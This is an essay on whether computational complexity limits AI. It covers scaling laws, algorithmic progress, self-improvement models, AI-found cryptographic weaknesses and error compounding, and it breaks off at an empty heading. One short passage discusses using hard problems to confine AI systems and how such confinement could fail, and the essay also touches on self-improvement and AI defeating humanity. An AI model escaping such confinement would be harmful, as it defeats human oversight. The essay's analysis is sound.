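Experiments support the idea that neural networks owe much of their success to the structure of the data. Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues showed in 2016 that a standard image network could memorise 50,000 pictures with random labels. It learned nothing that helped with new pictures, although the same network did well on them when the training labels were correct. The philosophers Batterman and Woodward conclude in *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions* (2025) that limits on the network alone cannot explain its success. They point to features of natural images that earlier researchers had measured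 in photographs of a wooded park in New Jersey. Brightness usually changes slowly within an object and sharply at its edge, and this pattern looks much the same at every scale. Classical learning theory allows for any possible data, so it predicts failures that do not occur with photographs.

### Parity and intermediate steps

A function can be built entirely from small parts and still be very hard to learn. Hirahara's parity rules are an example; they depend on whether the number of 1s at certain positions is odd. A small deep network can compute such a rule by combining two bits at a time, but the usual way of training networks does not find that network.

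That method, gradient descent, slightly changes each adjustable number in the network in whichever direction reduces the average error. It works when a nearly correct network makes fewer errors than a bad one. Suppose the rule uses 32 secret positions in strings of 100 bits. A network that has found 31 of them is right on exactly half of all strings, the same as a network that has found none. The error doesn't fall until the network has found all 32, and there are about $10^{26}$ sets of positions to try.

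Kim and Suzuki (2024), in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*, prove that gradient methods fail on this task if training uses only the final answers and the gradients contain tiny errors. Kim and Suzuki then add the intermediate results to the training data. For 32 positions there are 31 of these, each the parity of two earlier values. At each step the network has to pick two values out of at most 130, so there are fewer than 8,400 possible pairs. With a separate error signal for each step, a simplified transformer learns the whole rule in a single update.

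They also show that the network can learn without being given the correct intermediate answers. It then generates its own steps and uses additional data to check whether the earlier ones are sound before building on them. This takes more updates, but their number grows only logarithmically with the number of positions. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) reports a similar contrast for the parity of a complete string. The guarantee that a transformer will learn this parity is much better if it works through the string step by step than if it has to answer at once.

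Both theorems have limits. The negative result allows an adversary to choose the errors in the gradients, and it does not cover methods that compare individual examples with one another, such as Gaussian elimination, which learns parity easily. The positive result concerns a one-layer network and a task that someone has already divided into steps. Still, it shows why language models benefit from training on worked solutions, which provide something close to the graded series of problems that Minsky had asked for. People also have to count to find the parity of a long string, because they cannot see it at a glance.

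### The power law

Structure may keep the cost of learning from growing exponentially, but the cost can still be enormous. Researchers measure it with scaling laws, formulas that relate a model's error to its size, data or computing power. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the basic form as

$$L(C) = L_\infty + A\,C^{-\alpha}.$$

Here $C$ is the amount of computation, and $L$ is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next piece of text. The floor $L_\infty$ exists because no predictor could always guess what a writer will put next. The exponent $\alpha$ sets how quickly the rest of the loss shrinks as $C$ grows.

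The loss is the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the piece of text that actually came next. A loss of 6 means the typical probability was about 1 in 400, and a loss of 3 means about 1 in 20. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues trained transformers with between 768 and 1.5 billion adjustable numbers on up to 23 billion pieces of text. They fitted curves that had no minimum loss above zero, and found that the loss followed a power law in each resource (model size, data and compute) as long as the others were plentiful.

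| Resource | Exponent | Effect of ten times as much | Increase needed to halve the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computation | 0.050 | 11% lower loss | About 1,000,000 times |
| Adjustable numbers | 0.076 | 16% lower loss | About 9,000 times |
| Data | 0.095 | 20% lower loss | About 1,500 times |

The last column follows from the exponents. If the loss falls as $C^{-0.05}$, halving it takes $2^{1/0.05} = 2^{20}$, or about a million, times as much computation. Later work has not changed this figure much. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) surveys the published measurements and finds exponents of about 0.05 in nearly all of them when the fit leaves out the floor.

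Scaling laws have been reliable enough for planning. OpenAI accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of its compute. But a scaling law summarizes measurements, and its slope can differ between training methods. No theorem guarantees that the law will continue to hold for larger models.

The curse of dimensionality may explain why the exponents are so small. Utkarsh Sharma and Jared Kaplan proposed in 2020 that the exponent for model size is about $4/d$, where $d$ is the number of independent ways in which the data actually vary. An exponent of 0.076 would then correspond to about 53 dimensions, which is far fewer than the thousands of words a model reads at once but still enough to make error fall slowly as models grow.

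### A steep polynomial and a true exponential

The philosopher Toby Ord makes a general case against these numbers in an essay for the research organisation Forethought, *The Scaling Paradox* (2025). He defines accuracy as one divided by the loss. The 2020 law then says that the computation needed grows as the 20th power of the accuracy:

$$C = k\,a^{20}.$$

A power this high is hardly better than an exponential in practice, even though the growth is polynomial and the problem is therefore tractable by the usual definition. For every whole number $n$ from 2 to 143, $n^{20}$ is larger than $2^n$. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Ord said that developers had paid for a first million-fold increase and might manage a second, but that after a third "probably it's game over".

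Under the 20th-power law, equal gains in accuracy require smaller and smaller multiples of computation. Raising the accuracy from 1 to 1.1 takes about 6.7 times as much computation, while raising it from 2 to 2.1 takes only about 2.7 times as much. Under a true exponential, where the score rises with the logarithm of the computation, every equal gain requires the same multiple. Ord finds this exponential pattern in a chart that OpenAI published with its o1 model in 2024, in which scores on a mathematics competition rise in a straight line while the computation grows by constant factors. He points out that trying every possible solution produces the same relationship.

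But the straight line may partly reflect the test. If each question takes ten times as much computation as the one before, a system gains one point for every tenfold increase in computation. If each question took only twice as much as the last, the same increase would gain the system more than three points. A percentage score also cannot rise in a straight line forever, since it stops at 100. Exponential growth in computation on a test is therefore weaker evidence of brute force than exponential growth on a single family of problems, such as finding the shortest tours through more and more cities.

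Ord's measure of accuracy has a related weakness, because it counts as error the floor in the loss, which comes from unpredictability in the text that even a perfectly intelligent reader would face. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted a law with a floor of 1.69 to the models that led to their language model Chinchilla. Ord correctly observes that the total loss improves even more slowly under this law than under a pure power law, because it can never fall below 1.69. But Hoffmann's figures imply that halving the part of the loss above the floor takes about 90 times as much computation, not a million.

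### Rare concepts and scientific accuracy

Vishaal Udandarao and colleagues reported in 2024 that models trained on pictures and captions need exponentially more data for each equal gain in recognising a concept. They counted how often about 4,000 concepts appeared in five training datasets and compared the counts with the performance of 34 models. On this pattern, a concept with 100 examples would need 10,000 times as many to be recognised as well as one with a million. Most concepts are rare, so collecting more pictures from the web helps mainly with concepts the models already recognise.

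This is a serious objection to a system meant to work in an open world. It applies most directly to systems that learn each concept separately. Someone who has never seen an okapi can identify one from the description "like a short giraffe with striped legs", because both parts of the description are familiar. The models in the study apparently seldom combined familiar concepts in this way. Their results don't show how well systems that can read a description and reason about it would do.

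Peter Coveney and Sauro Succi argued in 2025 that scaling laws put the reliability that science requires out of reach. With an exponent of 0.05, cutting an error to a tenth takes $10^{20}$ times as much computation, whereas averaging random measurements does so with 100 times as many measurements. They also warn that the number of accidental correlations grows quickly with the size of a data set. Their argument would be decisive if a model had to reach scientific accuracy by predicting text ever more precisely. But a model can also run a program to calculate a planet's orbit, or have a computer check its proof, and the exponent for predicting text does not limit the accuracy of those tools.

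### What the loss leaves out

The most important reply to all these critics is that a tiny improvement in a model's loss can reflect a large improvement in its ability to reason. Suppose a detective novel of 100,000 words ends by naming one of ten suspects. A model that cannot use the clues gives the murderer's name a probability of 1 in 10, while a model that can solve the mystery gives it a probability close to 1. Solving the mystery reduces the loss on that word by about 2.3, but it reduces the average loss for the whole book by only 0.000023.

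A reduction in average loss need not bring a new ability, since it could come from better prediction of commas. Scaling laws predict the average loss very well but not which abilities will come with it, so they cannot support a forecast that AGI will or will not arrive at a certain loss.

The value of an ability may also rise much faster than any technical score. The LessWrong post *Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series* suggests that a $100,000 query could be worthwhile if it solved an open research problem that a $100 query could not. Its author did not know whether such thresholds exist. The AI refutations of the exponential time hypothesis suggest that they do, at least in mathematics, where a nearly correct proof is worth far less than a correct one. Ord accepts the general point, writing that developers were impressed by the scaling laws because there was still a lot of room to spend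 more and the possible benefits were large enough to justify even very high costs.

### Better algorithms

Better training methods can supply part of a million-fold increase in effective computation. A method that reaches the same loss with a third of the computation has the same effect as tripling the computing budget. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated these gains in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), and their figures imply that training became about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023.

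Ord replies that such gains lower the constant in front of the formula but don't change the exponent. Computer scientists don't consider an exponential algorithm practical just because it runs three times as fast. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested whether this is true of language models. They removed recent improvements from a small transformer one at a time and measured how much more computation it then needed. Most improvements reduced the computation by less than a factor of two. The complete set made the transformer 7.9 times as efficient as an older type of network, the LSTM, which is less than the 21.7 times predicted by multiplying the individual gains.

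Gundlach and colleagues then trained transformers and LSTMs at a range of sizes. At a fairly high loss the transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM, but at a lower loss it was 29 times as efficient. The transformer's loss falls more steeply with scale, so its advantage grows. Ord is therefore right about most improvements, which only changed the constant, but probably wrong about the largest one. Measured logarithmically, Gundlach and colleagues attribute 88 per cent of the gains they could account for to two changes whose benefits depend on scale. One is the switch to transformers, and the other is training large models on more data, as Hoffmann recommended.

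The evidence for large models is indirect. In *The least understood driver of AI progress* (Epoch AI, February 2026), Ho notes that the experiments stopped at about $10^{18}$ operations, while the conclusions extend to $10^{23}$. Ho thinks that better data may explain much of the remaining progress. Developers now filter their training text heavily and train models on text written by other models. In one early case, a small model kept 97 per cent of a larger model's ability with 3 per cent of the training computation. Such savings are possible only after someone has trained the larger model.

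For that reason, estimates of the yearly gain differ according to what they measure:

- *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three estimates that agree closely, with the computation needed for a given result halving every six to eight months. One of them comes from *The Price of Progress* (2025), also led by Gundlach, which puts algorithmic gains at about three times a year. It found that the price of a given level of performance fell faster, by five to ten times a year, partly because of competition and cheaper hardware.
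- Ho's own best guess for 2026, including training after the first stage, is ten times a year. He gives an 80 per cent chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50.
- MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, arrives at 16 to 60 times a year, but for matching what an earlier model could already do.

*The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Scaling Laws in AI* (Lu, 2026) offers a way to combine these savings with the scaling laws. The $C$ in a scaling law counts abstract operations, not the resources needed to carry them out. Returns can therefore diminish exactly as the law predicts while engineers keep progress practical by reducing the resources each operation needs.

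### Computation and spending up to 2026

The computation used to train notable models has itself grown exponentially, by a factor of about 4.1 a year according to Gundlach and colleagues. At a factor of four a year, a million-fold increase takes ten years. If better algorithms contribute another factor of three each year, the equivalent of a million-fold increase takes less than six. When resources grow exponentially, a loss that follows a power law falls by a constant percentage each year, and a score that rises with the logarithm of resources increases by a constant amount each year.

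The best score on Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many tests, has risen in a straight line since September 2024, by about 14 points a year. The first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, appeared that month, when OpenAI's o1-mini scored about 137. Two years later, Epoch AI's *AI software progress* put GPT-6 Astra at 166. Models without this kind of reasoning had gained only about 6 points a year, so the change of method mattered as well as the extra computation. Epoch AI also reports that GPT-5 used less training computation than its predecessor GPT-4.5, because OpenAI concentrated on the later stages of training for a smaller model.

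Ord expects these gains to become harder to achieve. In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), he argues that reinforcement learning, which produces the reasoning models, improves even more slowly with computation than the first stage of training. He thinks most of its benefit comes from letting models think for longer, which raises the cost of each use. In a February 2026 forum thread, *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread*, he predicted that the contribution of extra computation to AI progress would fall by about half, with a noticeable slowdown from 2027. He allowed that a new method might arrive in time to prevent this. The index scores up to September 2026 show no slowdown, but he had expected little or none by then.

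The argument then depends on how long the spending can keep growing. Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026) reports that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together spent over $210 billion on capital investment in the third quarter of 2026, 84 per cent more than a year earlier. They expected to spend $720 to $740 billion over the full year, much of it on data centres. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimates that Anthropic's spending on computation was growing fourfold each year and OpenAI's threefold. Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027* reports a forecast by the analysts TrendForce that the combined investment of nine large cloud companies would double to $957 billion in 2026 and then grow by 60 per cent in 2027.

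Growth at this rate cannot continue indefinitely. Saxena (2026), in *Capex to Consume Nearly All Hyperscaler Operating Cash Flow in 2026*, reports that investment would soon use almost all the cash the largest cloud companies generate from their operations, so further increases would depend increasingly on borrowing or outside investors. If the nine companies' investment kept doubling every year, it would match the output of the world economy in about seven years.

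Once spending levels off, progress would depend on cheaper chips and better methods. If chips deliver about a third more computation per dollar each year and algorithms become three times as efficient, effective computation would grow fourfold a year. By the 2020 formula, halving the loss would then take about ten years instead of six. It could take longer if Gundlach and colleagues are right that the largest algorithmic gains appear only as computation grows, or much less time if AI systems find better algorithms faster than people do.

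## Whether complexity puts a ceiling on machine intelligence

AI systems that find better algorithms can also help to build better AI systems. In the 1960s the statistician I. J. Good suggested that a machine more intelligent than any person could design a still better machine, which could design another, leading to an "intelligence explosion". Some critics accept that machines will reach the human level but think complexity will then make each gain in intelligence so much harder than the last that machines will stall a little above that level or improve only slowly.

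### Naam's argument from chemistry

Naam, in *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*, draws an analogy with computational chemistry. Molecules are still hard to simulate, even though a dollar now buys trillions of times as much computing power as it did when the field began in the 1950s. Exact simulation is hopeless for more than a few electrons. The fastest approximate methods take about $N^2$ steps for a system of size $N$, and Naam suggests that designing intelligence might be as hard as that.

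These two kinds of difficulty differ greatly. A trillion times as much computing power allows only about 40 more particles if each one doubles the work, but a system a million times as large if the work grows as $N^2$. In chemistry, $N$ is the number of atoms or electrons, but nobody knows what to count in the design of a mind. Engineers may also find a way to avoid the hardest calculation, as they did for protein folding with AlphaFold.

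To see what $N^2$ would mean for self-improvement, suppose that designing a mind of intelligence $I$ takes work proportional to $I^2$, and that a designer's output is proportional to its own intelligence. Call the human team's intelligence 1, and let the team build an AI of intelligence 2. That took four units of work, so a designer of intelligence $I$ can do $4I$ units, and its successor has intelligence $J$, where

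$$J^2 = 4I, \quad\text{so}\quad J = 2\sqrt{I}.$$

The AI with an intelligence of 2 builds one at 2.83, which builds one at 3.36. The series approaches 4 but never passes it, because an AI at 4 can only build another at 4. Naam gives these gains as about 40 per cent, then 19 per cent, then less each time, up to a total doubling.

*Complexity no Bar to AI* quotes a different figure from his original post, in which an AI twice as intelligent as its makers could build a successor only 70 per cent as intelligent as itself. That follows if a builder of intelligence $I$ can build an AI of intelligence $J = \sqrt{I}$, since $\sqrt{2}$ is about 71 per cent of 2. But under that rule, makers of intelligence 1 can only build an AI of intelligence 1, so they could not have built the AI of intelligence 2. The essay adds that an AI can always match its own intelligence by copying itself.

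Naam concludes that intelligence will not take off unless the difficulty of designing it grows almost linearly. This is correct within his model, but the height of the ceiling depends heavily on how the difficulty grows.

| Work to design intelligence $I$ | Next two successors after 2 | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| $I$ | 4, 8 | None |
| $I^{1.1}$ | 3.76, 6.66 | 2,048 |
| $I^{1.5}$ | 3.17, 4.32 | 8 |
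| $I^2$ | 2.83, 3.36 | 4 |
| $I^3$ | 2.52, 2.72 | 2.83 |
| $2^I$ | 3, 3.58 | 4 |

These figures are multiples of the combined intelligence of everyone who worked on the first AI, so a machine at 4 would already be far beyond the human level. Hertling (2014), in *the singularity is still closer than it appears*, compares the question to Drake's equation for the number of alien civilisations, because nobody knows the values that go into it precisely enough.

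The table also shows that exponential difficulty gives the same ceiling as quadratic difficulty, so the ceiling comes from two other assumptions, not from a combinatorial explosion. One is that every designer starts from scratch. If an AI can instead build on its own design, it only has to do the work of the improvement, and with quadratic difficulty $J^2 = I^2 + 4I$. The series then runs 2, 3.46, 5.09, 6.80, and keeps growing without limit by nearly two units per generation. With exponential difficulty, the series runs 2, 3.58, 4.72, 5.50, and the gains keep shrinking, though there is still no ceiling.

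*Complexity no Bar to AI* objects in particular to the other assumption, that every designer has the same amount of time and hardware. If the hardware doubles with each generation, even a designer that starts from scratch escapes the ceiling. Intelligence eventually doubles every generation too if difficulty is quadratic, but rises by only about one unit per generation if difficulty is exponential.

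Naam also gives a real example of a system that improves itself. Intel uses tens of thousands of people and probably millions of processor cores to design better processors, which then help to design the next ones. Yet the time needed to double a chip's capacity has stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence against a sudden explosion, but it is no evidence of a ceiling, because a constant doubling time is still exponential growth.

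### Diminishing returns to research

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2022), the philosopher David Thorstad uses the history of research to argue against the claim that machine intelligence will grow faster and faster until it exceeds the average person's by orders of magnitude. He thinks such unusual growth needs unusually strong evidence. In one model by Nick Bostrom, for example, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months.

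Thorstad's main reason for doubt is that good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond where the easiest fish are caught first. A billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, yielded more than 40 approved drugs in the United States in the 1950s, but less than one by the 2000s. Between 1971 and 2014, chipmakers kept doubling the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, but the productivity of their research fell by a factor of eighteen, so they had to put in far more people and money. He attributes this decline to the problems themselves, which AI researchers would also face.

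Diminishing returns do not necessarily slow progress, because the AI doing the research may improve faster than the problems get harder. Suppose that each doubling of an AI's ability takes 1.5 times as much research as the last and makes the AI twice as productive at research. Each doubling then takes three-quarters as long as the one before, so progress accelerates. If each doubling instead takes three times as much research as the last, it takes 1.5 times as long, and progress slows. *the ai explosion might never happen* describes the same two outcomes for software that improves itself on fixed hardware.

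Thorstad's figure for chips gives a rough threshold for accelerating progress. There were about 21 doublings between 1971 and 2014, and research productivity fell eighteen-fold over that period, so each doubling took only about 14 per cent more research than the last. In a field like this, progress would accelerate if each doubling made researchers more than 14 per cent more productive. Better chips evidently did not help chip designers that much, since the industry had to keep hiring. An AI that does the research itself might gain more from each improvement.

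He also expects bottlenecks, because a single slow step, such as building power stations or chip factories, can hold back everything else. If engineers make nine-tenths of a process instantaneous but cannot speed up the rest, the whole process becomes only ten times as fast.

His last reason is that exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains in performance in chess, Go and weather prediction. The number of transistors in the best circuits grew about 33-million-fold in fifty years, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times as intelligent. However, whether the gains in chess look linear depends on the scale used, and there is no agreed unit of intelligence to settle which scale is right. In the standard Elo rating system, every 400 points of advantage multiply a player's odds by ten, so when a player's rating rises linearly, the odds against a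 fixed opponent rise exponentially.

Thorstad is more successful against the arguments on the other side. David Chalmers had compared Alan Turing, who helped to invent the computer, with an average person to argue that gains in intelligence bring proportionate gains in the ability to design intelligent systems. Thorstad replies that one example from the start of a field, when easy discoveries were still available, is weak evidence about the hundredth round of self-improvement. Bostrom had assumed that chips improved with constant research effort, but the eighteen-fold increase in that effort contradicts him. Thorstad accepts that diminishing returns may not seriously hinder research that goes only a little beyond current knowledge, and he does not argue that machines will stop near the human level.

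### The speed of progress at Anthropic

By 2026 there was direct evidence that AI was speeding up AI research. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, studied Anthropic's internal data for 11 weeks and published the results in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and AI assistance accounted for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration.

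The estimate is uncertain. Lorica reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how one analyses the tests, and that including other companies' models lowers it to 1.4. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that this included the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders cannot check METR's finding that neither bottlenecks nor strongly diminishing returns were yet impeding further acceleration.

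A fixed-resource model like Naam's predicts smaller gains with each generation. Anthropic's gains did not shrink, but its spending on computation was growing about fourfold a year. The finding therefore shows that fixed-resource models poorly predict what AI companies will achieve while they can still expand, but not what would happen if their resources stopped growing.

How much of the credit belongs to AI is also in dispute. METR was confident that faster growth in training computation did not explain the change. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, points instead to the computing power that researchers use to test ideas. He uses a formula in which the speed of software progress is proportional to

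$$(\text{research labour})^{0.55} \times (\text{research computation})^{0.45}.$$

With computing power fixed, doubling the speed takes about 3.5 times as much labour, but if computing power doubles too, twice as much labour is enough. Tadepalli argues that a company with more productive researchers would naturally give them more computing power, and that AI's share of the acceleration then falls below half. The formula also illustrates Linch's point in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research* (2026) that if labour alone doubled the speed despite diminishing returns, AI must have multiplied the research work by much more than two.

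In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) takes the assessment as strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating. A doubling of speed rules out the view that a shortage of computing power stops any such gain from the start. The shortage could still take effect later, and some improvements may appear only when companies train larger models. One doubling is compatible with all three kinds of self-improvement that Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* distinguishes: the kind that explodes, the kind that multiplies the pace by some factor, and the kind that soon fizzles out.

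Forecasters have drawn bolder conclusions. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that superintelligence would arrive within a year if the acceleration compounds, though she calls this extrapolation naive. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, expect AI to be able to replace the best human AI researchers in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. If they are right, such systems will soon provide far better evidence about the ceiling than any of these models can.

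### Eight steps from hard problems to a small effect

Another version of the argument starts with the tasks that intelligent machines would face, and concludes that superhuman AI would not change much. *Complexity no Bar to AI* reconstructs it like this:

1. Most tasks that an intelligent agent needs to solve are in difficult complexity classes, such as the NP-hard problems.
2. An agent can solve such tasks only when they are small.
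3. The best agent can therefore solve only slightly larger ones than its rivals.
4. Solving a slightly larger problem brings only a slightly greater reward.
5. Slightly greater rewards make little difference in the long run.
6. So an AI that becomes the best agent will make little difference.
7. If each AI makes little difference, all of them together will make little difference.
8. So AI will have only a small effect in the long run.

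The essay's objection to the first step is that real tasks seldom require exact answers in the worst case. An agent can also change the task. A warehouse robot that sees poorly can find its way if someone paints lines or puts barcodes on the floor. The essay has no separate objection to the second step, but the solvers that handle 85,900 cities or millions of logical variables are evidence against that step.

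The third step overlooks differences in speed and resources. Even if each added unit of size doubles the work, a machine a million times as fast as a person can handle problems about 20 units larger. If the person can manage size 10, the machine can manage about 30. Aaronson, whom the essay quotes, makes the more general point that to defeat humanity, robots would only need to be smarter than people, with imperfect heuristics that are better than the imperfect ones people got from evolution. They would not have to solve every NP problem in polynomial time.

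The essay counters the fourth step with cases where a small advantage decides the outcome. An athlete can win a race by a fraction of a second, and a shipping company with thin profit margins can beat its rivals by saving 1 or 2 per cent of its costs. It counters the fifth by arguing that small advantages accumulate. Judging by their ratings, the best chess program of 2016 would have scored about 94 per cent against Magnus Carlsen at his peak. It would have won 99.8 per cent of five-game matches if no games were drawn.

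The sixth step only combines the earlier ones. The seventh fails because AI systems are easy to copy. It takes millions of children and more than 15 years of training to produce one human Go champion, but anyone with the program can copy AlphaZero to another computer. A billion systems of human ability could change the world even if they solved no problem that a person cannot. The eighth step is the conclusion, and it fails because it depends on the earlier steps.

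The essay also uses animals to show that diminishing returns can go together with enormous consequences. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, 113 times as many as a cat's, and people are arguably not 113 times as clever. Yet people went to the moon and drove many species to extinction. The comparison is loose, since elephants have about three times as many neurons as people and have done neither, but it does show that a modest advantage can sometimes be enough to produce such large effects.

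Readers have raised some fair criticisms of the essay. One is that a problem's complexity class is useful evidence despite many exceptions. Sorting takes about $n \log n$ steps, which is a good reason to expect it to be easy, and the difficulty of exact quantum simulation is a good reason to look for another method. Results about typical cases and approximate answers are even better evidence. Another criticism is that random choices probably do not make intractable problems tractable, because most theorists expect that deterministic algorithms can solve the same problems with only a polynomial slowdown. A third is that quantum computers are a counterexample to the essay's point about how much constant factors matter, because they would be slower at each operation but need far fewer operations for some tasks.

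These criticisms correct details, and the second slightly reduces the number of ways around the first step. The argument still fails, because it needs all of its premises to be true. A weaker conclusion holds, which is that superhuman machines will have little advantage on some problems.

### Proven limits and presumed ones

In *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is*, written for the investment firm Pebblebed, Adams (2026) argues that fears of superintelligence depend on a word with no technical definition, while complexity theory defines hardness precisely and for every possible algorithm. A hard problem is therefore hard for any solver, however intelligent. Adams suggests using hard problems to confine AI systems, as cryptographers use them to keep out eavesdroppers, and expects naturally occurring ones to limit machines as they limit people.

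Aaronson's point is that one solver can be much better than another even if the same limit applies to everyone. Adams also assumes that certain problems are hard, which nobody has proved. Matrix multiplication is an example of a problem with a proven limit. A matrix is a grid of numbers, and most of the computation in neural networks is matrix multiplication. The method taught in school takes about $n^3$ operations to multiply two $n$-by-$n$ matrices. Over several decades researchers reduced the exponent from 3 to about 2.37, and many expected it to reach 2.

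In October 2026 OpenAI published a method for multiplying matrices with an exponent of 9/4, and in November it published an AI-generated proof that no method can have a lower exponent. Andreas Maier describes both results in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*. Ignoring constant factors, multiplying two matrices with 10,000 rows and columns takes $10^{12}$ operations with the school method and $10^9$ with the new one. According to the proof, no intelligence can get this down to the $10^8$ operations that many researchers had hoped for.

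Some limits therefore hold regardless of cleverness, and this one is stricter than experts had expected. It still lies above the human level, since people had only reached an exponent of 2.37 and an AI system went further. It also doesn't limit intelligence as a whole. A designer who cannot improve the exponent can still build faster chips, reduce the constant factor or find a network that needs fewer multiplications.

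Cryptography provides a test case for problems that people presume, but have not proved, to be hard. HAWK, a digital signature method, was a candidate for a US standard meant to resist quantum computers and had survived two years of expert review. In July 2026, Anthropic reported in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* that a Claude model, working with one researcher, had found an attack that effectively halves HAWK's key strength, in 60 hours and at a cost of about $100,000. HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day. For a key strength of 128 bits, halving means that an attacker needs about $2^{64}$ steps instead of $2^{128}$. This is about 18 billion billion times less work, although the number of steps still grows exponentially.

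HAWK had not come into use, but on 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI announced weaknesses in some of the cryptography that already protects the internet. Their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* says that each company found the weaknesses separately while testing unreleased models. The companies named no algorithms and saw no immediate threat to the public. The Record reported that Britain's cybersecurity agency had confirmed that the discovery was new and valid.

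This is a difficulty for Adams's proposal, because someone who wants to confine an AI behind a hard problem has to choose a particular one, and experts cannot always tell a problem that is truly hard from one that nobody has solved yet. None of this contradicts P ≠ NP, since most problems that cryptographers use are not known to be NP-hard.

Much of the presumed hardness has still held up. The two companies say that their findings do not affect the newer US standards for resisting quantum computers, and the Financial Times reported that the findings do not break RSA-2048, a standard used in online finance. RSA relies on the difficulty of splitting a large number into its prime factors. PostQuantum.com reported in September that Claude had helped to factor RSA-896, an 896-bit test number. By the usual estimate, factoring a 2,048-bit number with the best published method takes tens of billions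 of times as much work, though nobody has proved that a much faster method is impossible.

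## Whether errors multiply as tasks get longer

Even a machine with no ceiling on its intelligence would be of limited use if it could not finish a long job without a fatal mistake. The computer scientist Yann LeCun, who pioneered convolutional networks, argues that language models have this problem by design. They write an answer one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. All possible answers form a search tree, and the correct ones form a small tree inside it. LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, supposes that each token has a probability $e$ of leaving the smaller tree. An answer of $n$ tokens is then correct with probability

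$$P(\text{correct}) = (1-e)^n.$$

The formula applies to any chain of steps in which one failure makes the whole chain fail. With an error rate of 1 per cent per step, a chain of 100 steps succeeds 37 per cent of the time, and one of 1,000 steps succeeds 0.004 per cent of the time. LeCun concludes in his slides that auto-regressive LLMs are "doomed" and that the problem is "not fixable (without a major redesign)". He said the same at a New York University seminar in September 2025, according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto-regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*.

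If the only remedy for an error is to start again, the number of attempts needed also grows exponentially with the number of steps. Someone who can check only the finished chain needs about three attempts on average for 100 steps, 23,000 for 1,000 steps and $4 \times 10^{43}$ for 10,000 steps.

### What correction changes

Checking every step removes this explosion. If a checker detects each wrong step and the system repeats only that step, 1,000 correct steps take about 1,010 tries.

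Voting can help even without a checker. Suppose the system tries each step three times and takes the majority answer. In the worst case, wrong answers always agree, so the step fails whenever at least two tries are wrong. The probability of that is $3e^2 - 2e^3$, which is about 0.0003 when $e$ is 0.01. A chain of 1,000 steps then succeeds 74 per cent of the time, using three times as much computation. With more votes per step, the system can complete much longer chains.

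| Tries per step | Chance that a step fails | Success over 1,000 steps | Success over 1,000,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 0.004% | Practically zero |
| 3 | 1 in 3,400 | 74% | Practically zero |
| 5 | 1 in 100,000 | 99% | 0.005% |
| 7 | 1 in 2.9 million | 99.97% | 71% |

Seven tries per step carry a chain to a million steps about as reliably as three carry it to 1,000.

These figures assume that the tries fail independently. If one step in 1,000 is so confusing that the model always gets it wrong, voting cannot correct it, and a chain of 1,000 steps succeeds at most 37 per cent of the time. Voting also requires dividing the task into steps and comparing the answers to each one, which is easy for sums but hard for the paragraphs of a legal brief.

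LeCun's formula, at least in its simple form, also assumes that errors are independent, which he called "a very strong assumption" in a 2024 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Yann Lecun*). The formula also treats every error as permanent. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Contra LeCun on autoregressive LLMs are doomed* points out that a model reasoning in writing can make a wrong estimate, notice it and still reach the right answer. Strictly speaking, such a slip never left the tree of correct answers, so $e$ is the rate of mistakes that the model fails to repair, which may be far lower than the rate at which it makes them.

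Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, proposes testing LeCun's formula against a model with recovery, in which a system that goes wrong has some chance of recovering at each later step. If a system goes wrong with probability 0.01 per step and recovers with probability 0.1, it is on track about 91 per cent of the time, however long the task. Miranda has not yet published results, so choosing between the two models requires other experiments.

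### From multiplication to puzzles

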